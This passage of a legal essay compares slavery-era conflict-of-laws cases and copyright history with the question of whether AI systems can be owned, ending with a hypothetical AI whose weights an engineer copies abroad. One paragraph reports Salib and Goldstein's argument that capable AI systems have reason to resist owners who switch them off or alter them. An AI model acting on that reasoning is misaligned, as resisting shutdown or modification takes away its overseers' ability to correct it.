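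The group also lost in the Michigan Supreme Court in July 2026, but Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented. She doubted that an eighteenth-century English jurist's reading of Genesis was a sound basis for Michigan's law on animals, and would have considered whether the science of chimpanzees should change that law. In *The Importance of Dissent* (2026), Jake Davis, a lawyer for the group, counts hers as the fourth opinion from a state's highest court to find merit in its arguments. None of the four changed the result of a case, but Davis thinks the legal distinction between persons and things is weakening.

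Wilson cited successes abroad. In 2016 an Argentine judge granted the writ to a chimpanzee named Cecilia and sent her to a sanctuary in Brazil. A Colombian court did the same for a bear in 2017, but other Colombian judges later overturned that ruling.

American judges have thus refused habeas corpus to animals whose inner lives were hardly in dispute. Lawyers for an AI system would first have to prove that it has an inner life, whereas Happy the elephant's opponents did not contest hers.

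### Statutes that deny personhood

Some American states have legislated on AI personhood without waiting for a lawsuit. In 2022 Idaho denied personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of a person in 2023. Utah's H.B. 249, passed in 2024, forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, H.B. 469, would declare AI systems nonsentient (unable to feel) and bar them from marrying, owning property or running a company.

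Under the presumption of thinghood, these laws change little, since no court in those states had treated an AI system as a person. They are meant to prevent courts from doing so. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, lists such legislation among the options open to states and says it would stop judges from gradually recognising AI systems as persons.

Statutes that deny personhood to AI systems are positive law, but Mansfield asked Steuart for a law that gave a master power over a man. The Idaho statute gives nobody power over anything. It denies personhood to lakes as well as to software, without making anyone the owner of a lake. A company's rights in its AI system still come from copyright, trade secret law and contract.

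The statutes would matter if an AI system turned out to have a claim to liberty. Without H.B. 249, a Utah judge who became convinced that a system could suffer and wanted to be let alone might reason, as Mansfield did, that nobody had shown her a law allowing the company to hold such a being. The statute prevents this reasoning by forbidding her to recognise the system as a person. It would then work rather like a slave code, although the legislators who passed it presumably did not think they were depriving anyone of anything.

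A judge who thought the result odious would still have to read the statute strictly. Denying a being personhood does not permit cruelty to it. Animals are not persons in New York, yet the state punishes people who torture or abandon them. Alexander and colleagues point out that the law already protects the welfare of beings it classes as objects. A legislature could protect AI systems in the same way without repealing a statute like Utah's.

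A legislature can decide how its courts must treat a thing, as Shaw said of Louisiana's slave law, but Ohio's proposed declaration that AI systems are nonsentient could not determine whether they feel.

### Persons made by law and persons recognised by it

Scholars who discuss AI personhood often mean one of two kinds, which Alexander and colleagues distinguish as fictional and natural. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, because doing so is useful, and it can dissolve them for the same reason. It recognises natural persons because of what they already are. "Natural" here means that no decree created them, so a manufactured being could in principle be a natural person.

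A company, like the royal monopoly on salt, exists only if some law creates it, and no judge would presume one into being. If AI personhood were of that kind, an AI system would not be a person where the law was silent. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot named Sophia a citizen, and any legal effect this had came entirely from the announcement. Only recognition as a natural person would put an AI system in Somerset's position, with freedom as the default.

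Alexander and colleagues think today's systems should remain objects, partly because it is hard to say who the person would be. A company can copy a model, run thousands of instances of it, retrain it or merge it with another, whereas a writ of habeas corpus orders a jailer to produce one particular body. But they argue that some future systems should receive full recognition, with rights to life, due process and freedom from slavery.

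They argue that law has to make sense as a whole, and that it eventually won't if it treats humanlike systems as objects. This argument does not rely on machines being able to feel. People will want to marry their companion robots, leave them money or send them out to do business, but an object cannot legally marry, inherit or do business. They offer slavery as a warning. Rome let slaves run businesses but at first gave creditors no way to sue them. American law counted slaves as people when it apportioned seats in Congress and as property when their masters sold them.

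The weakness of this argument is that a legal system can also be consistent by refusing to treat AI systems as persons. A state that bars robots from marrying, inheriting and contracting, as the Ohio bill partly would, has no contradiction to resolve. American slave law was contradictory because slaves were people, who committed crimes, made agreements and ran away, so the courts could not keep up the pretence that they were goods. If AI systems cause the same contradiction, it will be because of what they are and can do, and the argument will then depend on the question it was meant to avoid.

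Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, draws a similar distinction but reaches a more cautious conclusion. He says states grant legal personality either because it is useful or because a being deserves it. He thinks any state could make an AI system a legal person, but that none has to and, at present, none should. He finds the comparison with slavery "powerful but perilous", because it can trivialise emancipation and it overlooks the difference between feeling and imitating feeling. He is also sceptical of lawyers' proposals to revive the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let his slave trade with, as a model for AI agents. He accepts that it would work, rather like a limited company, but doubts that its origin in slave law recommends it.

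Chesterman would keep AI systems as property for now and reconsider if one ever demonstrated consciousness, empathy and accountability. He thus accepts the presumption of thinghood but would let evidence overturn it. He is too confident, though, when he writes that machines do not suffer but only simulate a response, because he also concedes that nobody yet understands consciousness even in human beings. That concession makes it reasonable to demand evidence before changing the law, but it does not support a flat denial that machines suffer.

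### Whether an AI system can be rightly owned

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, defends ownership most directly. In her 2010 chapter *Robots Should Be Slaves*, she argued that people should build robots as servants they own and treat them that way. Since people decide what robots are and what robots want, a robot with a claim to freedom would exist only because someone chose to make it. She thinks this would be a mistake, because it would divert care and money from human beings. The title is misleading, because she defends owning robots on the grounds that they are not persons, and she urges designers to keep it that way.

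In 2017 Bryson and two lawyers, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, added that if a self-driving car were a legal person, its maker could avoid accountability by telling an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Chesterman similarly warns that developers could build autonomy into a system and then disclaim control of it.

This is a strong objection to fictional personhood, since companies already use subsidiaries to limit what they owe. Alexander and colleagues reply that the law can still hold makers responsible, as it holds employers responsible for their staff and sometimes parents for their children. The objection is much weaker against natural personhood, because knowing whom to sue is a convenience, and nobody would accept that as a reason for owning a person.

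The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015) that owning some possible AI systems would be wrong. Two beings deserve different treatment only if there is a relevant difference between them, and they do not think that being manufactured is one. A system with the same kind of mind as a human being would therefore have the same moral claims. They add that its makers would be responsible for its existence and largely for its character, so they would owe it more than they owe a human stranger, as parents owe more to their own children.

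In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a different case for giving AI systems legal rights. They argue that a capable system has every reason to resist an owner who may switch it off or alter it at will, and that rights to hold property and make contracts would give it something to lose by resisting. Because this argument rests on usefulness to humans, it could justify only rights that a legislature chose to grant. It would give a judge no reason to find such rights where the law was silent.

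Bryson disagrees with Schwitzgebel and Garza less than the titles of their papers suggest. She says that people should not make machines with moral claims, and they say what would follow if someone did. But companies train their models rather than designing them piece by piece, so a company might follow her advice as well as it could and still produce a system that could suffer. Her argument would then imply that the company had made a mistake, but not that it owned the system.

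## Whether ownership of an AI system would survive a border

A country that decided some AI systems were persons could stop anyone from owning them within its territory, but it could not decide this for other countries. A company might then own a system in one country but not in another. Something similar can happen even where nobody thinks the system is a person, because much of what the company owns is intellectual property, and each country's copyrights and patents exist only under that country's law. Few people think copyright odious, but in this respect it is as local as title to a slave.

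### Mansfield on copyright

A statute of 1710 gave British authors copyright for fourteen years, renewable once. London booksellers, who had bought the rights to popular books, claimed that the common law also gave authors, and anyone who bought their rights, an older copyright that never expired. Scottish printers denied this and reprinted books once the statutory term ran out. One of them, Alexander Donaldson, opened a shop in London and advertised prices thirty to fifty per cent below usual.

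The Court of King's Bench decided for the booksellers in *Millar v. Taylor* (1769). Andrew Millar had sued a printer, Robert Taylor, for selling James Thomson's poem *The Seasons* after its statutory copyright had ended. According to the legal historian Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Millar v. Taylor (1769)*, the jury found that before 1710 booksellers had commonly bought perpetual copyrights from authors and used them to provide for their families. Mansfield could have relied on that custom but relied mainly on natural justice. He thought an author deserved to earn money from his "own Ingenuity and Labour", and he said he was reasoning from principles "before and independent of" the statute.

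Three years after *Millar*, Mansfield held in *Somerset* that no such reasoning could introduce slavery. O'Conor, the Lemmons' lawyer, later called that remark a truism, because he thought every kind of property needed a law to create it. Mansfield disagreed, since in 1769 he had upheld a property right that he thought no statute had created. His two judgments are consistent, because an author claimed the fruits of his own labour and a slaveholder claimed the fruits of someone else's. Justice Aston, who sat with Mansfield in both cases, said in *Millar* that a man may have property in his own body, life and labours, which makes it hard to see how another man could own them.

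But Mansfield was not a neutral judge of copyright. The report of *Donaldson v. Becket* (1774) reprints the end of his opinion in *Millar*, where he said he had been counsel in most of the earlier cases and had "travelled in it for many years". He had argued for the London booksellers, so he may have come to the argument from natural justice because his clients needed it.

Justice Yates, who dissented, objected that a perpetual copyright would restrain "all the Rest of Mankind from their natural rights". Like Hargrave in *Somerset*, he presumed that people keep a liberty until some law takes it away. Mansfield accepted that presumption for Somerset but not for printers.

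The House of Lords overruled *Millar* in 1774, when Donaldson appealed against an order that barred him from ever printing *The Seasons*. The Lords first asked the common-law judges for advice. By the count in the report, eight of the eleven who answered thought authors had a common-law right to publish their work first, and six thought the 1710 statute had taken away the right to sue under the common law. Deazley argues in his *Commentary on Donaldson v. Becket (1774)* (2008) that the clerks misrecorded one judge and that six of the eleven thought the common-law right had survived the statute. The Lords ruled for Donaldson anyway. Lord Camden called the claimed right "as odious and selfish as any other". Mansfield kept silent, because peers seldom defended their own judgments on appeal.

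Textbooks usually say that the Lords found an old right that the statute had ended for published books. Deazley thinks the Lords found that the right had never existed. On either reading, an author could sue over copies of a published book only under the statute.

The United States Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Wheaton v. Peters* (1834), after its former reporter sued his successor for republishing his volumes. According to the summary in U.S. Reports, Congress had created the right in 1790 "instead of sanctioning an existing perpetual right".

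Copyright in published books therefore came to satisfy all three claims of the positive-law theory. A statute creates it, anyone may copy where no statute forbids it, and the right stops at the border. It had already stopped at the one between England and Scotland. Deazley's *Commentary on Hinton v. Donaldson (1773)* (2008) describes how Scotland's highest civil court rejected the common-law copyright that Mansfield had upheld. Until the Lords decided Donaldson's appeal, a bookseller could own a perpetual copyright in London that had no force in Edinburgh, although both cities had the same king and Parliament.

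Camden called perpetual copyright odious because he feared that booksellers would monopolize learning and charge whatever they liked. A shorter term largely meets that objection. Few people would object in the same way to a copyright of 28 years, though it depended just as much on local law. O'Conor was therefore right that a kind of property can depend on local law without being suspect.

### Treaties in place of comity

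In the case of the child Med, the Slaters asked a Massachusetts court to respect a right that Louisiana had created. A copyright owner rarely has to ask a foreign court to do this, because treaties require most countries to grant foreign owners a separate right under domestic law.

The main copyright treaty is the Berne Convention of 1886. Under article 5 of its current text, each member country gives foreign authors the same rights as its own citizens, along with some minimum rights that the treaty lists. Authors do not have to register their work. Protection does not depend on whether the author's own country protects the work, and it is "governed exclusively by the laws of the country where protection is claimed". A programmer in one member country therefore acquires a separate copyright in every other one as soon as she writes her code.

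Patents are even more local, because an inventor has to apply for one in each country. Article 4bis of the *Paris Convention for the Protection of Industrial Property* makes each country's patent independent of every other country's patent for the same invention. WIPO's *Summary of the Paris Convention for the Protection of Industrial Property (1883)* explains that one country's grant does not oblige others to grant a patent, and that no country may refuse a patent merely because another has refused it. An inventor who applies in one member country has twelve months to apply in others without losing the original filing date.

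Countries still differ over what they will patent. Chiruvolu and colleagues report that in February 2026, in a case about a neural network, the UK Supreme Court dropped the test that had governed patents on computer programs. The ruling made more AI tools patentable in Britain but did not change what an American patent covers.

The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (2017), usually called TRIPS, brought secrets under a general treaty duty. Members concluded it in 1994 and have since amended it. Article 39 obliges them to protect secrets on much the same conditions as American trade secret law. The holder of a secret must be able to stop others from acquiring or using it "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". That covers breach of contract, breach of confidence, and taking information from someone whose breach the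 taker knew about or was grossly negligent in not knowing about.

If Massachusetts and Louisiana had been bound by a rule like article 5 for slaves, without the list of minimum rights, the Slaters would have gained nothing. Massachusetts would have had to give them only the rights over slaves that its own citizens had, which were none. Equal treatment of foreigners is thus compatible with the positive-law theory. The Berne Convention and TRIPS go further by setting minimum rights that every member must create. The fugitive slave clause also went further, but by obliging Pennsylvania to give effect to a Maryland master's title under Maryland law.

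These treaties protect an AI company's code more clearly than its model weights. TRIPS requires members to protect computer programs, including the company's code, as literary works. It excludes "mathematical concepts as such" from copyright and does not mention model weights, whose legal status already differs from country to country. A company could argue that the weights are part of a program, but a country that rejected the argument would probably not be breaking the treaty. Chambers notes that none of the treaties the United States has joined has special rules for AI. The company's best claim to treaty protection for its weights is therefore under article 39, and that claim weakens once the weights are public.

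### When a court refuses foreign law

Courts still have to apply foreign law in many disputes, such as one over who bought a ship in a foreign port. Under the public policy exception, they do not apply a foreign law that offends the basic principles of their own legal order. Two decisions of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, show the scope of this exception.

In *Oppenheimer v Cattermole* (1975), a Jewish refugee who had become British in 1948 was receiving a pension from Germany. A tax treaty exempted the pension from British tax if he was still a German citizen as well. A Nazi decree of 1941 had stripped Jews living abroad of their citizenship, so he would benefit if the court ignored the decree. The Lords ruled against him because post-war German law restored such people's citizenship only if they applied for it, and he had not. But Lord Cross added that the decree was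 "so grave an infringement of human rights" that English courts should not recognise it as a law at all.

In *Kuwait Airways v Iraqi Airways* (2002), the Lords refused to recognise a foreign decree, and this time the refusal decided the case. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq seized ten of Kuwait Airways' aircraft and transferred them by decree to its own state airline. Normally an English court would have applied Iraqi law to decide who owned aircraft in Iraq. The Lords disregarded the decree because it was a gross breach of international law, and the United Nations Security Council had told all states not to recognise the annexation of Kuwait. Lord Nicholls warned that judges should use this power "exceptionally and with the greatest circumspection".

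Both decisions go further than Shaw did. He thought a Massachusetts court could not declare void what was lawful inside Louisiana, whereas the Lords treated Iraq's decree as having no effect even in Iraq. But courts reserve this modern power to disregard foreign law for extreme cases. It would cover a title to a human being today, because international law now forbids slavery, which it did not in 1836. No such rule protects AI systems, so a court that wanted to disregard another country's law on owning them would have to extend its own view of human rights to beings that are not human.

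The exception is also of little use against a right that a treaty requires, because that right is usually part of the court's own law. When an American company sues in London for copyright infringement, it sues under the British copyright statute, so the judge has no foreign law to refuse.

A government that changes its law to escape a treaty duty breaches the treaty, unless the treaty allows the change. Article 17 of the Berne Convention allows governments to control or forbid the circulation of any work. China relied on it to defend a law that denied copyright to works its authorities had banned. In 2009 a World Trade Organization panel held that China could ban the works but could not deny them copyright.

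Shaw accepted a similar limit. He thought independent states could agree by treaty to return one another's fugitive slaves, and that a judge would then be bound by the agreement. In his view this would not wrong the fugitives, because "no stranger has a just claim to the protection of a foreign state" that does not want to protect him. But he insisted on reading such an agreement no more broadly than its plain words.

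### One system in two countries

Suppose a company in Country A trains an AI system called Wren, which A's law treats as property. In Country B, the highest court has held that systems like Wren are natural persons, so nobody there may own, confine or delete one. Both countries belong to the World Trade Organization.

One of the company's engineers, a citizen of B, copies Wren's weights and software from the company's offices in A to a machine that the company owns in B. He then gives control of the machine to a charity in B, which cares for Wren and can speak for it in court. The company sues in B.

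The company would get its machine back. Under Shaw's rule, movable goods remain their owner's property abroad only if every nation treats such things as property, and a computer is property in both countries. But the court would let the charity move Wren to another machine first. Similarly, a master could not have reclaimed a slave in Boston by claiming ownership of the clothes the slave was wearing.

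Shaw's refusal to recognise a foreign title does not defeat the company's copyright claim, because B itself granted the copyright. B's court can award damages and order the charity to stop using the software. The order would inconvenience Wren without imprisoning it, because different software can run the same weights.

The company's claim to the weights is harder to decide. If B's copyright statute does not cover them, the claim fails, as an ordinary claim would. If it does, B has one law that gives the company control over copies of the weights and another under which nobody may control Wren. A computer normally has to load a copy of a model's weights to run it, so an order against copying would stop Wren from running at all. Mansfield's approach suggests that a judge who thinks it odious to control a person would not infer such a power from a statute about copying. She could still award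 the company money for the engineer's unauthorised copying. TRIPS seems to allow this compromise, since article 44 lets a country whose law rules out an injunction offer a declaration and adequate compensation instead.

The company's trade secret claim for damages against the engineer survives. Shaw thought Massachusetts should provide a remedy if its citizens wronged a foreigner who was acting lawfully under his own country's slave law, and the engineer took the weights in A, where the company's secrecy was lawful. The result is uncomfortable because B's court would make one of its own citizens pay for freeing someone B regards as a person.

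The charity is in a better position. In *Forbes v Cochrane and Cockburn*, the admirals who let escaped slaves stay on a British ship owed their master nothing, because they had done him no wrong. The company would reply that the charity knew how the engineer had obtained the weights, and that this makes the acquisition dishonest under TRIPS. The charity's best answer is that article 39 protects only information "lawfully within" the holder's control, and that in B nobody can lawfully control the contents of a person's mind. The company could respond that it lawfully controlled the same information in A. B's judges would have to decide which country's law determines whether the control was lawful, and TRIPS has no rule on this. Whatever they decided about damages, they would not forbid the charity to run Wren, for the same reason they would not enforce a copyright in the weights against it.

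Other secrets on the machine, such as customer records and training methods, have nothing to do with Wren's freedom. The company can recover those.

**Breach of licence.** Suppose a firm in B had rented another copy of Wren under a licence it signed in A, promising to pay a monthly fee and to delete its copy at the end. On Shaw's reasoning, the company can collect unpaid fees because the contract was lawful where the parties made it. Shaw's example was a note for the price of a slave, which required the buyer only to pay money. The court would not order the firm to delete its copy, and would probably not award damages for the refusal, because deletion is illegal in B. Since *Ralli Brothers* (1920), English courts have refused to enforce a promise to do what is unlawful in the place of performance.

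Suppose the company had also sold a copy in A for $2 million on credit, and the buyer then moved to B without paying. On Shaw's reasoning the company would win, just as a New Orleans slave seller could sue on a note in Boston. A modern judge might hesitate, because it is very unlikely that any court would now enforce the price of a human being, even if the sale was lawful where it took place. A judge in B who thought Wren's claim to liberty equal to a human's would refuse too, as Chief Justice Chase would have done in *Osborn v. Nicholson*. But if she took Lord Nicholls's warning seriously, she would notice that most other countries allowed such sales and would probably make the buyer pay.

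The claim for deletion or return of the copy in B fails. B would see an order to delete the copy as an order to kill a person, and an order to send it back to A would be the kind that the Slaters failed to obtain for Med. TRIPS does require courts to have the power to order the destruction of infringing goods, but article 46 makes an exception where that would be "contrary to existing constitutional requirements". B would have a strong case if its constitution already protected Wren's life when it joined the treaty. If its judges extended the constitution to AI systems afterwards, A could argue that the requirement was not "existing".

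The company therefore keeps most of its claims to money and ordinary goods but loses every claim that requires B's court to use force against Wren. Shaw would have divided the claims in nearly the same way.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Because the engineer copied the weights without removing them, Wren can be the company's property in A and a free person in B at the same time, whereas Somerset could not be both aboard the *Ann and Mary* and free in London.

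The copy also makes it doubtful that Wren crossed a border at all. Wren may be more like a child born in a free state to an escaped slave than an adult whose master brought him there. Shaw cited *Commonwealth v. Holloway*, in which Pennsylvania's court held that the Constitution's requirement to return fugitives did not cover a child born in that state to a fugitive slave, because the child had never escaped. If B signed a treaty to return AI systems smuggled out of A, a judge who read it as strictly might hold that it did not cover a copy made in B.

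The copy's freedom in B would not help the original in A. If B's judges thought the two copies were a single person, they would have to accept that this person was both free and owned. It seems easier for them to say that B is protecting one person and A is holding another. They could free the original only by claiming that B's law applied in A, which would contradict the principle that local law stops at the border.

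The company may not need a court. If it had encrypted Wren's weights and kept the key in A, the charity would have a file that nobody in B could run. The claim that there is no right where the law is silent would not change this, because it only denies the owner a remedy. Steuart needed no remedy while Somerset was in chains, and it was Somerset's friends who went to court. B's court could order the company to hand over the key, but it could enforce the order only if the company had money or staff in B.

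A company that foresaw this would keep its weights out of B and let customers there use Wren over the internet. A judge in B could not say that Wren had entered the country merely because its answers had. Similarly, slaves in the South did not become free when the cotton they had picked was unloaded in Boston for Massachusetts mills. Chambers raises a similar difficulty for copyright. When servers, developers and users are in different countries, a claimant may have to prove that some infringing act took place in the United States.

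B's rule could also hurt its own economy. AI companies might refuse to build data centres there or to sell their best systems to its firms. A could complain to the World Trade Organization that B was failing to protect A's companies' trade secrets, and if A won and B did not comply, A could obtain permission to raise tariffs on B's exports. How much this hurt B would depend on how many countries sided with it. Mansfield knew that freeing enslaved people in England could cost slaveowners a great deal, but the owners could not threaten England's trade as easily as a modern country could threaten B's.

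B can reduce the risk. Under article 27 of TRIPS, it may refuse to patent an invention if preventing the invention's commercial use is necessary to protect morality, but a ban in its own law is not enough. It could also pay companies for the copies it frees. Congress paid slaveowners in the District of Columbia when it freed their slaves in 1862, though many abolitionists had objected to paying masters for people they had no right to hold.

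Wren's status in B would not bind A either. Alexander and colleagues expect countries to answer such questions differently, creating conflicts of law. A could follow Louisiana's old rule that a person freed by another country stays free, or it could refuse to recognize that freedom, as Mississippi did in *Mitchell v. Wells*. If A had a statute denying personhood to AI systems, its judges would have the clear enactment that Justice Handy looked for in Mississippi but did not find.

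On Shaw's reasoning, someone like Med could lose a free state's protection by going home willingly with her master. Wren could lose B's protection without deciding anything, because if the charity's computers automatically saved a backup on a server in A, the company would have a new copy to claim there as its property.
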